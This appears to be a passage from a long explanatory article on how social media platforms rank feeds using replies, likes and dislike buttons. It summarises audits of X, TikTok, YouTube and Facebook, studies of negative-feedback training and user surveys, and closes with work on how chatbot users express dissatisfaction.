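Outrage does not always mean disagreement with the post. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), Korean YouTube videos that condemned other people had 73% more comments than videos that did not, but also 16% more likes. The study measured outrage in the videos, not among viewers, and many commenters may have shared it.

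### How the choice of buttons changes the log

People can only express an opinion through the actions an interface offers. In the example with 1,000 viewers, a post received 30 likes, all from people who approved of it, and 18 replies, 12 of them from people who objected. If those viewers had the same opinions but different buttons, the log would change as follows:

| Actions offered | Reactions recorded | Share from objectors |
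|---|---:|---:|
| Like only | 30 | 0% |
| Like and reply | 48 | 25% |
| Reply only | 18 | 67% |

This assumes that people who lose one button do not use another instead. Some would, but the experiments confirm that the available action can determine whether people engage more with posts they agree with or posts they disagree with. Mochon and Schwartz's participants responded to disagreement in opposite ways depending on whether they could comment or follow, and Buder's did so depending on whether they were asked about replying or reading. Barrie's site had no button for objecting, so most of the public reactions in the log probably expressed approval.

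The label on a button can affect how people respond to comments they disagree with. In 2013, the Center for Media Engagement showed 780 Americans a news article with eight comments, each next to a button labelled "Like", "Recommend" or "Respect". On comments supporting gay rights, people clicked "Respect" 1.69 times on average, compared with 1.02 for "Like" and 1.13 for "Recommend". On comments opposing gay rights, people who supported gay rights were more willing to click "Respect" than "Like" or "Recommend". The label made no difference on some other comments, but where it did, a click on "Respect" was weaker evidence of agreement than a click on "Like".

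On Twitter, a retweet passes on a post unchanged, while a quote adds the user's own words. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* treats retweets as endorsement and cites earlier work in which far-right American users had a higher ratio of quotes to retweets for Democratic politicians than for Republican ones. A platform that recorded both actions as shares would lose that distinction.

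Displaying other people's comments under a post can also change how users react to it. In a second campaign, Donati and Song showed the racial justice posts to about a million Facebook users and randomly varied the comments underneath. Opposing comments raised the combined number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with showing no comments, and raised clicks to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect on either. In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%.

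## What audits of social media feeds found

People may reply to a post because they disagree with it, but how much a reply changes their feed depends on how the platform scores replies. Outsiders can investigate this by reading the code a platform publishes or by collecting users' feeds.

### How much a reply counts

In 2023, when Twitter published its weights, it ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, as X's current code does. According to Partridge, in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply had a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75. Negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested", had a weight of −74, and reporting the post had a weight of −369.

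If the model gives a user a 5% chance of replying to a post, that adds 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.675 to the score, more than the 0.5 added by a like that is certain to happen. A 0.9% chance of negative feedback would cancel this by subtracting 0.009 × 74, or about 0.67. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed the large negative weight because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

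The two posts from the earlier example show how these weights affect ranking. The first had 30 likes and 18 replies from 1,000 viewers, 100 of whom objected to it. The second had 40 likes and 8 replies, and nobody objected. If the model predicted these rates correctly, the first post's average score would be 0.258 and the second's 0.128. If two of the 100 objectors also pressed "not interested", the first post's score would fall to 0.110, below the second's. A large negative weight can therefore correct the ranking even when few objectors use the button, as long as the model predicts those few presses correctly.

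The Knight Institute warns in its analysis that platforms change their weights often. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes an early version of the same file in which a reply had a weight of 27.

### The weights X released in 2026

X published its current weights in August 2026, having left them out of its May release. Foreground Digital, a marketing agency, lists them in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026):

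| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Negative feedback ("not interested" in 2026) | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2026 list also has separate weights for muting an author (−58.8) and blocking one (−31.2). A reply now counts ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times. A 5% chance of a reply adds 0.25 to a post's score, which a 0.6% chance of "not interested" would cancel. If nobody gave negative feedback, the first post in the example would still outscore the second under the new weights, by 0.105 to 0.060.

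JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, cites a comment there that rare actions need larger weights to have any effect on the score, so the weights don't simply measure how much X values each action. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.4% chance of replying, each adds 0.02 to the score. The formula also uses the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. JOPR therefore corrects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5.

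After computing the sum, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and ranks posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones below all others. But the August list has no separate weight for a hostile reply.

Code alone cannot show how often this happens, because it also depends on what the trained model predicts for real users and which posts are available to them. Two research teams therefore collected people's feeds and asked the users about their preferences or values.

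### Ranked and chronological timelines on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the timelines of 806 American Twitter users. The researchers collected the data in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published its weights. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each user, covering the page so the user couldn't see them yet. The researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

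Participants then answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how far left or right the tweet leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The study therefore has explicit feedback, which an ordinary log lacks, on the posts that an engagement-based system selected.

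The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked timeline |
|---|---:|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
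| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. Users said they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones.

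Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected only happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because they assumed that a platform trying to retain users would favour pleasant experiences. Readers might have mistaken disagreement for anger in an author's tone, but the results were broadly similar when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets' emotions, political leaning and hostility.

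The comparison does not show which user actions led the algorithm to choose these tweets. According to the code Twitter published that spring, the algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Hostile replies could have promoted angry political tweets, but so could retweets from people who agreed. The ranked timeline could also include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, which may explain part of the difference.

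The participants came from an online platform for paid tasks. They were younger than the Twitter users in a national election survey and more often Democrats (56% versus 43%). Each comparison covered a single moment, but over time a ranking algorithm can influence whom people follow and what authors write, which would also change the chronological timeline.

### Ranking by what users said they wanted

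Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third timeline. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. Each user's new timeline contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had rated, with ties broken at random.

This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Compared with the engagement-based timeline, this one did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

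Asking people what they want would stop a system from treating an angry reply as a request for more, but it could also remove political disagreement that people would benefit from seeing. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards the other political side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side.

Both versions could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement-based algorithm had already selected. A platform has thousands of candidates, perhaps including more civil posts from the other side that users would accept. The effect may also differ between kinds of groups. In a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues cite, ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues found the opposite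 for political parties.

### Comparing feeds with users' values

Epstein and colleagues asked people about their values rather than individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose to follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks.

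Epstein and colleagues trained a language model on human judgements and used it to label the values each post expressed. They then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. The feed's algorithm favoured posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted those that expressed caring and concern for others. Posts from strangers cannot explain this result, because the analysis included only posts from followed accounts.

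For each participant, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the order of the 19 values in the survey and their order in the feed or in the person's behaviour. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation between users' values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The average correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

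| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values promoted by the algorithm, replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The correlations between the values the algorithm promoted and users' own values are weak, but the promoted values matched Democrats' values less well than Republicans' in both the main study and the replication. For Republicans, the main study found a slight mismatch and the replication found a slight match. Users also underestimated the problem, since the values they thought the algorithm promoted had small positive correlations with their own.

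Likes and reposts matched people's values. Replies matched them much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) presents the study as finding that users engage more with content they disagree with. The paper's figures support a narrower claim about replies, which made up 6.8% of engagements.

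Epstein and colleagues propose that these few replies have a large influence because X weights replies so heavily. They cite the 2023 code, which gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. The confrontation effect would then feed back into the ranking. When a Democrat argued with a post, the algorithm would learn to show more posts like it, and those would provoke more replies.

### What the X study leaves open

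The study is observational. Epstein and colleagues did not change anyone's replies or X's weights, and they say that future work needs to test the proposed cause. They recorded engagement in the 24 hours after collecting the feed, so the replies in the data could not have influenced that feed. At most, those replies indicate a habit that might have influenced it earlier.

The estimate of that habit is based on little data. The engagement records cover 31,536 post views by 1,023 participants, a larger group than the main sample, but the analysis of likes, reposts and replies uses only 961 engagements from 149 people. If 6.8% of those engagements were replies, there were about 65, divided between the two parties.

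The figures for Republicans also suggest that replies are not the whole explanation. In the main study, the posts they liked, reposted and replied to all matched their values to some extent, but the values the algorithm promoted did not. It is not obvious why a system that learned only from each user's own actions would produce that result.

An algorithm that favoured widely popular posts could also produce the difference between the parties, even if Democrats sent no angry replies. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies from all users matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might argue more often, and declined to speculate further.

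To separate these explanations, researchers could ask randomly chosen users to stop replying to posts they oppose and see whether their feeds changed. X could also vary the weight of replies between randomly chosen groups. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomised the whole feed instead, assigning American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. This shows that the ranked feed as a whole has effects, but the experiment did not isolate the role of replies.

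### X's response

The strongest support for the reply explanation is the statement about angry replies from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier posted it on 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared, and called the component predicting replies the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said the July change, a "15x boost" to predicted replies on friends' posts, had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold.

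Bier was in a position to know and had little reason to invent a fault in X's own system. But the statement included no data, definition of ragebait or description of how X measured the reduction. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

The code released that August contains a similar but smaller change. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. That raises the weight from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase. Bier may have meant the added 15, or X may have used a different setting in July.

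Bier had announced what was probably the same change on 13 July, but gave a different reason. The announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), said that friends had been appearing less often in users' replies, which made the reply section feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Less ragebait may have been a side effect that X noticed later, or a goal that Bier didn't mention at first.

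The change could work without detecting anger. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of replying to a friend's post and the same chance of replying to a stranger's. With the August weights, that chance adds 1.0 to the score of the friend's post and 0.25 to the stranger's. The reduction for accounts the user doesn't follow then lowers the 0.25 to 0.19. Friends' posts would therefore displace many of the strangers' posts that people argue with.

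Using the relationship between two people as a rough guide to what a reply means should help when people mostly joke with friends and argue with strangers. It would do little for someone with few mutual follows, and it could show more unwanted posts to someone who regularly argues with a relative. A likely hostile reply to a stranger would still count in the stranger's favour.

### Facebook's "angry" reaction

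Facebook had faced a similar problem several years earlier, as Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021, using internal company documents. From 2017, Facebook's ranking gave each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like", so the post had probably engaged the person more.

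In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four times that of a like. By 2019, its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company set the weight to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

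That last result matters because platforms often fear that removing a signal will reduce use. But the public evidence consists of journalists' accounts of internal tests, and Facebook changed the weights of other reactions around the same time.

Facebook could easily set the weight of angry reactions to zero because it logged them separately. On X, setting the reply weight to zero would discard friendly replies along with hostile ones. Even an angry reaction is ambiguous, since a reader may be angry about the event in a news story but grateful to the person who posted it. A weight of zero therefore suits angry reactions better than a negative weight, which would penalise posts for reporting bad news.

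### The case for engagement, and the risk of echo chambers

Engagement ranking has advantages besides the amount of data it can use. People asked what they want may give the answers they think a researcher wants to hear, which is one reason economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements. The users in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Companies that sell advertising also have a financial reason to keep people on the platform.

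Platforms can use more than engagement to rank posts. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and include those predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can increase the share of users who return. But survey answers are still scarce, so engagement remains the main influence on rankings.

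A platform could instead ask users about their values once and rank every post by their answers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built such a system for X and tested it in experiments with 141 and 250 people. In the first experiment, a questionnaire determined the weight of each value. In the second, people set the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Participants could tell the new feed from X's own, although this became harder when they adjusted several values at once.

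Ranking posts by values produced an order almost unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ranking by values would therefore be a major change for users. Participants could recognise their values in a feed, but this doesn't establish that they would be happier using it for months.

The main worry is that people would see only posts that share their outlook. Epstein told 404 Media that the possibility of "value echo chambers" was a "very scary and dark reality", but speculated that many people want to see a range of views. Milli and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because their participants' choices removed posts from political opponents more than hostile posts.

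People may choose differently when they consider a whole feed rather than single posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished news that attracts engagement from news an ideal feed should prioritise. They considered the feed's balance and diversity, and weighed values such as trustworthiness against relevance. Someone might reject each of five posts that oppose their views but still want one or two of them in the feed. A system that adds up judgements of single posts, whether from replies or surveys, would miss that preference.

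## Tests of dislike buttons and other ways to object

A platform has to guess from a reply whether the user approved of a post. A "Not interested" button should make this guess unnecessary, and X's published weights show that a single press can count heavily. How well this works depends on what platforms do with a press and on who presses.

### Rejecting videos on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University tested TikTok's button with automated accounts, using the Android app on simulated phones. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

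In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed. It watched every video on the topic and skipped the others within two seconds. Videos on the topic soon made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking and 1.5% were about each of the other topics.

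The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to four new accounts by replaying the data that the app had sent to TikTok. In a separate check, copies received about as many cooking videos as the original. The researchers could therefore compare the effects of different reactions on accounts with the same history. For the next 200 videos, two copies skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".

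A preliminary test on cooking, which also included accounts that kept watching, shows how large the effects can be:

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---:|
| Kept watching | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The lowest figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no history of watching cooking videos. In the main experiment, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. The other five showed no significant difference.

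In the third phase, one account from each pair resumed watching the topic for 200 videos, while the other kept skipping or rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the other account in the pair.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
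| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that topics reappear within minutes after users stop pressing the button. But the accounts in the experiment also started watching again, which is new evidence of interest. No account stopped pressing the button and skipped the videos, so the experiment cannot show whether an objection wears off by itself. Some platforms intend the effect to be temporary. Meta has said that pressing "Show Less" on a reel lowers its ranking score for a time, according to Social Media Today.

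The button's location is also a problem, because users have to stay on a video to reject it. They find the button in the share menu or by holding a finger on the video. Kaplan and colleagues avoided using the share menu to collect video links because TikTok might have taken that as a sign of interest. Their accounts watched each video before rejecting it, and the button usually outweighed the viewing. But a person who watches an offensive video, looks for the button and gives up may leave only signs of interest.

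Few people would reject a topic as consistently as these accounts did. Real users also like, comment and follow, and may find a new interest while avoiding an old one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not claim that the button works equally well for real users.

### Mozilla's study of YouTube

An earlier study, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), did involve real users. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and recorded what YouTube recommended afterwards. They randomly assigned volunteers to groups. The button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, and no signal for the control group. Everyone in these groups could therefore reject videos in the same way, and only the signal YouTube received differed.

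The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended to the same person. Assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The table shows how much each signal reduced bad recommendations compared with the control group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---:|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
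| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that an early version of a similarity model flagged as likely to be bad. *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of Mozilla's study, reports that the rate in the control group was about 2.3% across all recommendations.

The 11% for "Not interested" and the 84% drop in TikTok's cooking test aren't directly comparable, because the studies measured different things. Kaplan's accounts rejected every video they recognised as belonging to a topic, while the comparison accounts kept watching videos on that topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they chose and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so they may have later watched videos similar to those they had rejected. YouTube may also have changed its controls since 2022.

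Mozilla called the controls inadequate. According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a YouTube spokeswoman replied that they "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable defence of the dislike button, since someone who dislikes one video about Ukraine may still want news of the war. It is less convincing for "Don't recommend channel", because there YouTube offers to do something specific. Using that control still left the rejected channel with 0.1% of recommendations, down from about 0.4%.

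### Training a model not to recommend

Part of the difficulty is that many recommenders learn only from positive examples. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, changed this in a Google system that serves short content to billions of users. Their model handles retrieval, the first stage of recommendation, which selects hundreds of candidates for a later stage to rank. It summarises a user's history as a list of numbers, s, and estimates the probability p(y | s) of recommending item y. Training usually minimises −log p(y | s) for items with positive feedback, which pushes their probability up. The Google researchers added a "not-to-recommend" term for items with negative feedback:

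loss = −Σ rᵢ × log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) − Σ wᵢ × log(1 − p(yᵢ | sᵢ))

The first sum covers positive examples and the second covers negative ones. The weights r and w set how much each example counts. If w is 1 and the model gives a disliked item a probability of 0.5, the item adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, the item adds only 0.01 and has little further effect on training.

Giving disliked items a negative weight in the usual formula would be simpler, but training would then push hardest against items that the model already almost never recommends. Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, and its slope is 1/p. At p = 0.001, that slope is 1,000, compared with about 1 for the new term.

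In a live test on the product's homepage, the new loss reduced the rate of dislikes by 2.44% compared with a model that ignored them. Giving the model past dislikes as input, without the new loss, reduced the rate by only 0.34%, which was not statistically significant. The new loss also reduced repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.60% and the number of users who dismissed recommendations by 2.05%, although the model had not learned from dismissals. The effects are small partly because later stages of the system already responded to dislikes.

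The researchers also used skips as negative examples in the product's full-screen feed. Users skip far more often than they press "dislike", so skips cover more of what they don't want. Google's measure of enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%.

A simulation tested how recommendations change when someone watches an item for a long time and then objects. In each of 2,000 runs, a simulated user went through 50 items. The researchers compared the model's next recommendations after a long view of the last item with those after an equally long view plus a dislike. The original model did not distinguish between them. When given dislikes as input, the model recommended about 23% fewer similar items after a dislike. Adding the new loss increased the reduction to 61% for items on the same subject and 64% for items by the same creator. A clear objection may therefore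 have little effect if designers record it but leave it out of the training objective.

### A limit on unwanted videos

De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, instead filter the output of an existing recommender, without retraining it. Their method puts an upper limit, α, on the average share of recommended items that users flag as unwanted. Every item has a score, and the system removes those that score below a threshold, λ. To choose the threshold, the designer takes past data from n users and calculates R(λ), the average share of flagged items that would have remained. The method uses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

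n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 users and a limit of 2%, R(λ) can be at most about 1.9%. The margin is there in case the next user flags everything. The limit then holds on average for any recommender, provided that new users resemble those in the data.

A high threshold can leave too few videos to fill the page. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already seen and not flagged. At first this broke the limit, because people occasionally flag a video only on the second viewing. The limit held again when they reused only videos that the user had watched for some time on the first viewing.

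The researchers tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app where users can press "Do not recommend" or "Report". The filtered recommendations met the targets, but ranking quality fell as the limit became stricter, and removing all flagged content meant removing or replacing every recommendation.

The guarantee covers only flags, and users may object to videos without flagging them. If only one in 20 people who don't want a video flags it, a limit of 1% on flagged videos would allow 20% of recommendations to be unwanted. Flags do seem to be scarce in the Kuaishou data, where only about 29% of users flagged anything in a month. Those who did watched more than 7,000 videos on average, and 60% of them flagged fewer than one in a thousand.

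Watching time would not be a good substitute for flags. De Toni and colleagues found that flagged and unflagged videos had similar viewing patterns, with many skipped immediately and others watched to the end. Kuaishou had also shown about 8% of these users a video they had already flagged.

### Who presses the button

Dislikes are easier to interpret than replies, but there are fewer of them. In the example of a post with 1,000 viewers, 100 people objected and 12 of them replied. Suppose 2% of objectors press "Not interested", so the log contains two presses. A designer who knows the 2% rate can divide the two presses by it to estimate that 100 people objected, but the standard error is about 70 people, because one press more or less changes the estimate by 50.

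More data would reduce this error, but not the bias from some people voicing objections more readily than others. Suppose 1,000 viewers dislike a cooking video and 1,000 dislike a political one. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second press the button, the log contains 10 objections to cooking and 100 to politics. A system trained on these counts would treat the political video as ten times as unwelcome. Inverse propensity scoring could correct the counts, but it requires the two pressing rates, which the log does not contain.

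De Toni and colleagues applied one threshold to all users and found that those who flag often have a disproportionate influence on it. The system may then remove more than necessary from the feeds of people who rarely flag anything. A separate threshold for each person would avoid this, but most people flag too little to calibrate one. Because flags were scarce, two recommenders that learned from them also had to replace more videos to meet the limit than two that ignored them.

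The design of the button can affect how often people object. Objecting to a recommendation takes at least two clicks with YouTube's own controls, but took one with Mozilla's button. Volunteers who could see Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who could not. Individuals varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When Mozilla excluded people who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Volunteers who could see Mozilla's button did not watch fewer videos than those who could not.

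Elizaveta Konovalova, a behavioural scientist, writes in Warwick Business School's *How social media platforms fuel extreme opinions and hate speech* that 42% of nearly 400 social media users in a study opposed a dislike button, which others could use to harass people. Participants were also more likely to give a like than a dislike. A missing dislike is therefore weak evidence of approval, as is a missing thumbs-down in a chatbot.

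People sometimes press "Not interested" for reasons other than disapproval. Li and colleagues describe a design student who pressed it on some posts to disrupt the usual suggestions because her feed had become repetitive. She wanted more variety, but a system could easily treat the presses as a sign that her tastes had changed.

### Surveys and quality ratings

A survey lets the platform choose whom to ask instead of waiting for the most motivated people to object. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cite. Five of the seven platforms there already asked users about individual items. Models that predict the answers can score every post, including those that nobody has rated. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted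 and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Some models also worked better on certain subjects or users than on others.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a large system in which Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether the rating will be favourable, using the main recommender's predictions of other actions as input. According to the surveys, 48.3% of the videos that Facebook's earlier rules identified as matching a user's interests actually did, compared with 63.2% for the new model.

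Facebook then used the model's score to promote or demote videos in an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. So asking people what they think does not necessarily make them less active. But the survey question is about interest, not approval. For example, the journalist on Threads might truthfully have said that a hostile post about transgender athletes matched their interests, because they cared about the subject.

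Meta has tried other wordings. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared the question about interests with one asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time and another asking how likely the viewer was to return for more posts like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers in 18 countries. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with those about time and 0.58 with those about interests, so the questions overlap but are not interchangeable. Answers about returning best predicted whether people came back the next day. That makes the question useful to a company seeking regular users, but expecting to return, like actually returning, doesn't necessarily mean that someone liked the posts, since they might come back for an argument.

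Random selection can still leave bias, because people can ignore a survey. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey after skipped videos as well as watched ones. They estimated response rates from age, region, activity and similar records, and gave more weight to answers from kinds of users who seldom respond. Inverse propensity scoring similarly gives more weight to clicks on results that users seldom examine. If annoyed users answer more often than contented users with the same records, this weighting will not correct for the difference.

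Quality ratings score the item itself, which avoids the problem of who responds. Paid raters, or models trained on their judgements, assess whether a post is informative, abusive or misleading, whoever is viewing it. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube once demoted videos it had classified as trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality scores from the rankings of randomly chosen users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. An A/B test lasting a few weeks could therefore favour the wrong ranking.

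A quality score can reduce the influence of posts that attract engagement by provoking people, but it cannot show whether a particular viewer objects to a well-made post. Platforms can also stop rewarding the reactions that provocative posts attract. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares as a reason to promote political posts. Unlike a penalty for comments, this change does not require Facebook to know whether a comment would be hostile.

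### When authors see only approval

The lack of a dislike button may also affect what people post. In *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*, Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) modelled an author who chooses among five political positions, from one extreme to the other, and tends to repeat whatever gets the best response. The author has 50 contacts, spread evenly over the same positions. Contacts are more likely to like a post close to their own view and to dislike one far from it.

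With the paper's formulas and settings, a post from the centre gets on average about 18 likes and 2 dislikes, and a post from either extreme gets about 14 likes and 13 dislikes. An author who sees only likes has a modest reason to prefer the centre, which leads by about 4 likes. Subtracting dislikes from likes increases the lead to about 15. In the simulations, authors initially chose an extreme position 40% of the time. By the twentieth post, this had fallen to 29% when they saw only likes and to 10% when they saw both likes and dislikes.

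The researchers, from Warwick and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, then had 600 people play a game with the same pay-offs. Players chose among five options, earning green points for simulated likes and, in one version, losing money for red points that represented dislikes. They chose the extreme options 27% of the time without red points and 13% of the time with them. Because the players were not expressing opinions, the game tested how people learn from such feedback, not how they behave in a political argument. University of Michigan researchers found a similar pattern on Reddit, which has downvotes. In *Tuning the tension*, they report that negative feedback encouraged users to moderate their tone, while positive feedback had no equivalent effect.

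The result depends on authors wanting to avoid dislikes. When Konovalova and colleagues assumed that authors with extreme views enjoyed annoying their opponents, adding dislikes made extreme posts more common. For authors who want to avoid dislikes, the count does not have to be public, as long as they can see it themselves. YouTube hid dislike counts from the public in November 2021 to protect creators from harassment, but creators can still see the dislikes on their own videos.

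## How users show dissatisfaction in chatbot conversations

Chatbot users can object to an answer by typing a reply, whereas users who object to a post often have to look for a button. Chatbot users also have a reason to object, because doing so may produce a better answer. A chat log can therefore contain the user's own words about what went wrong, which a click log lacks. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, quote a user who asked for an Instagram biography for an Apple Watch shop, received one and replied "SHORTER". A message count would include this reply as one more message, without recording the complaint that the answer was too long.

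### Five kinds of follow-up message

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divide users' feedback into one positive category and four negative ones. They used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations with at least one follow-up message and kept 223 after removing those that were offensive or not in English. Of these, 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

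The researchers then gave the categories to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to find the feedback. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the researcher's annotations. Its precision (the share of marked passages that were right) was 43%, and its recall (the share of real feedback that it found) was 58%. The model never confused praise with a complaint. But when the researchers left the categories out of the prompt and asked only for signs of satisfaction, it marked 693 passages, none of which matched.

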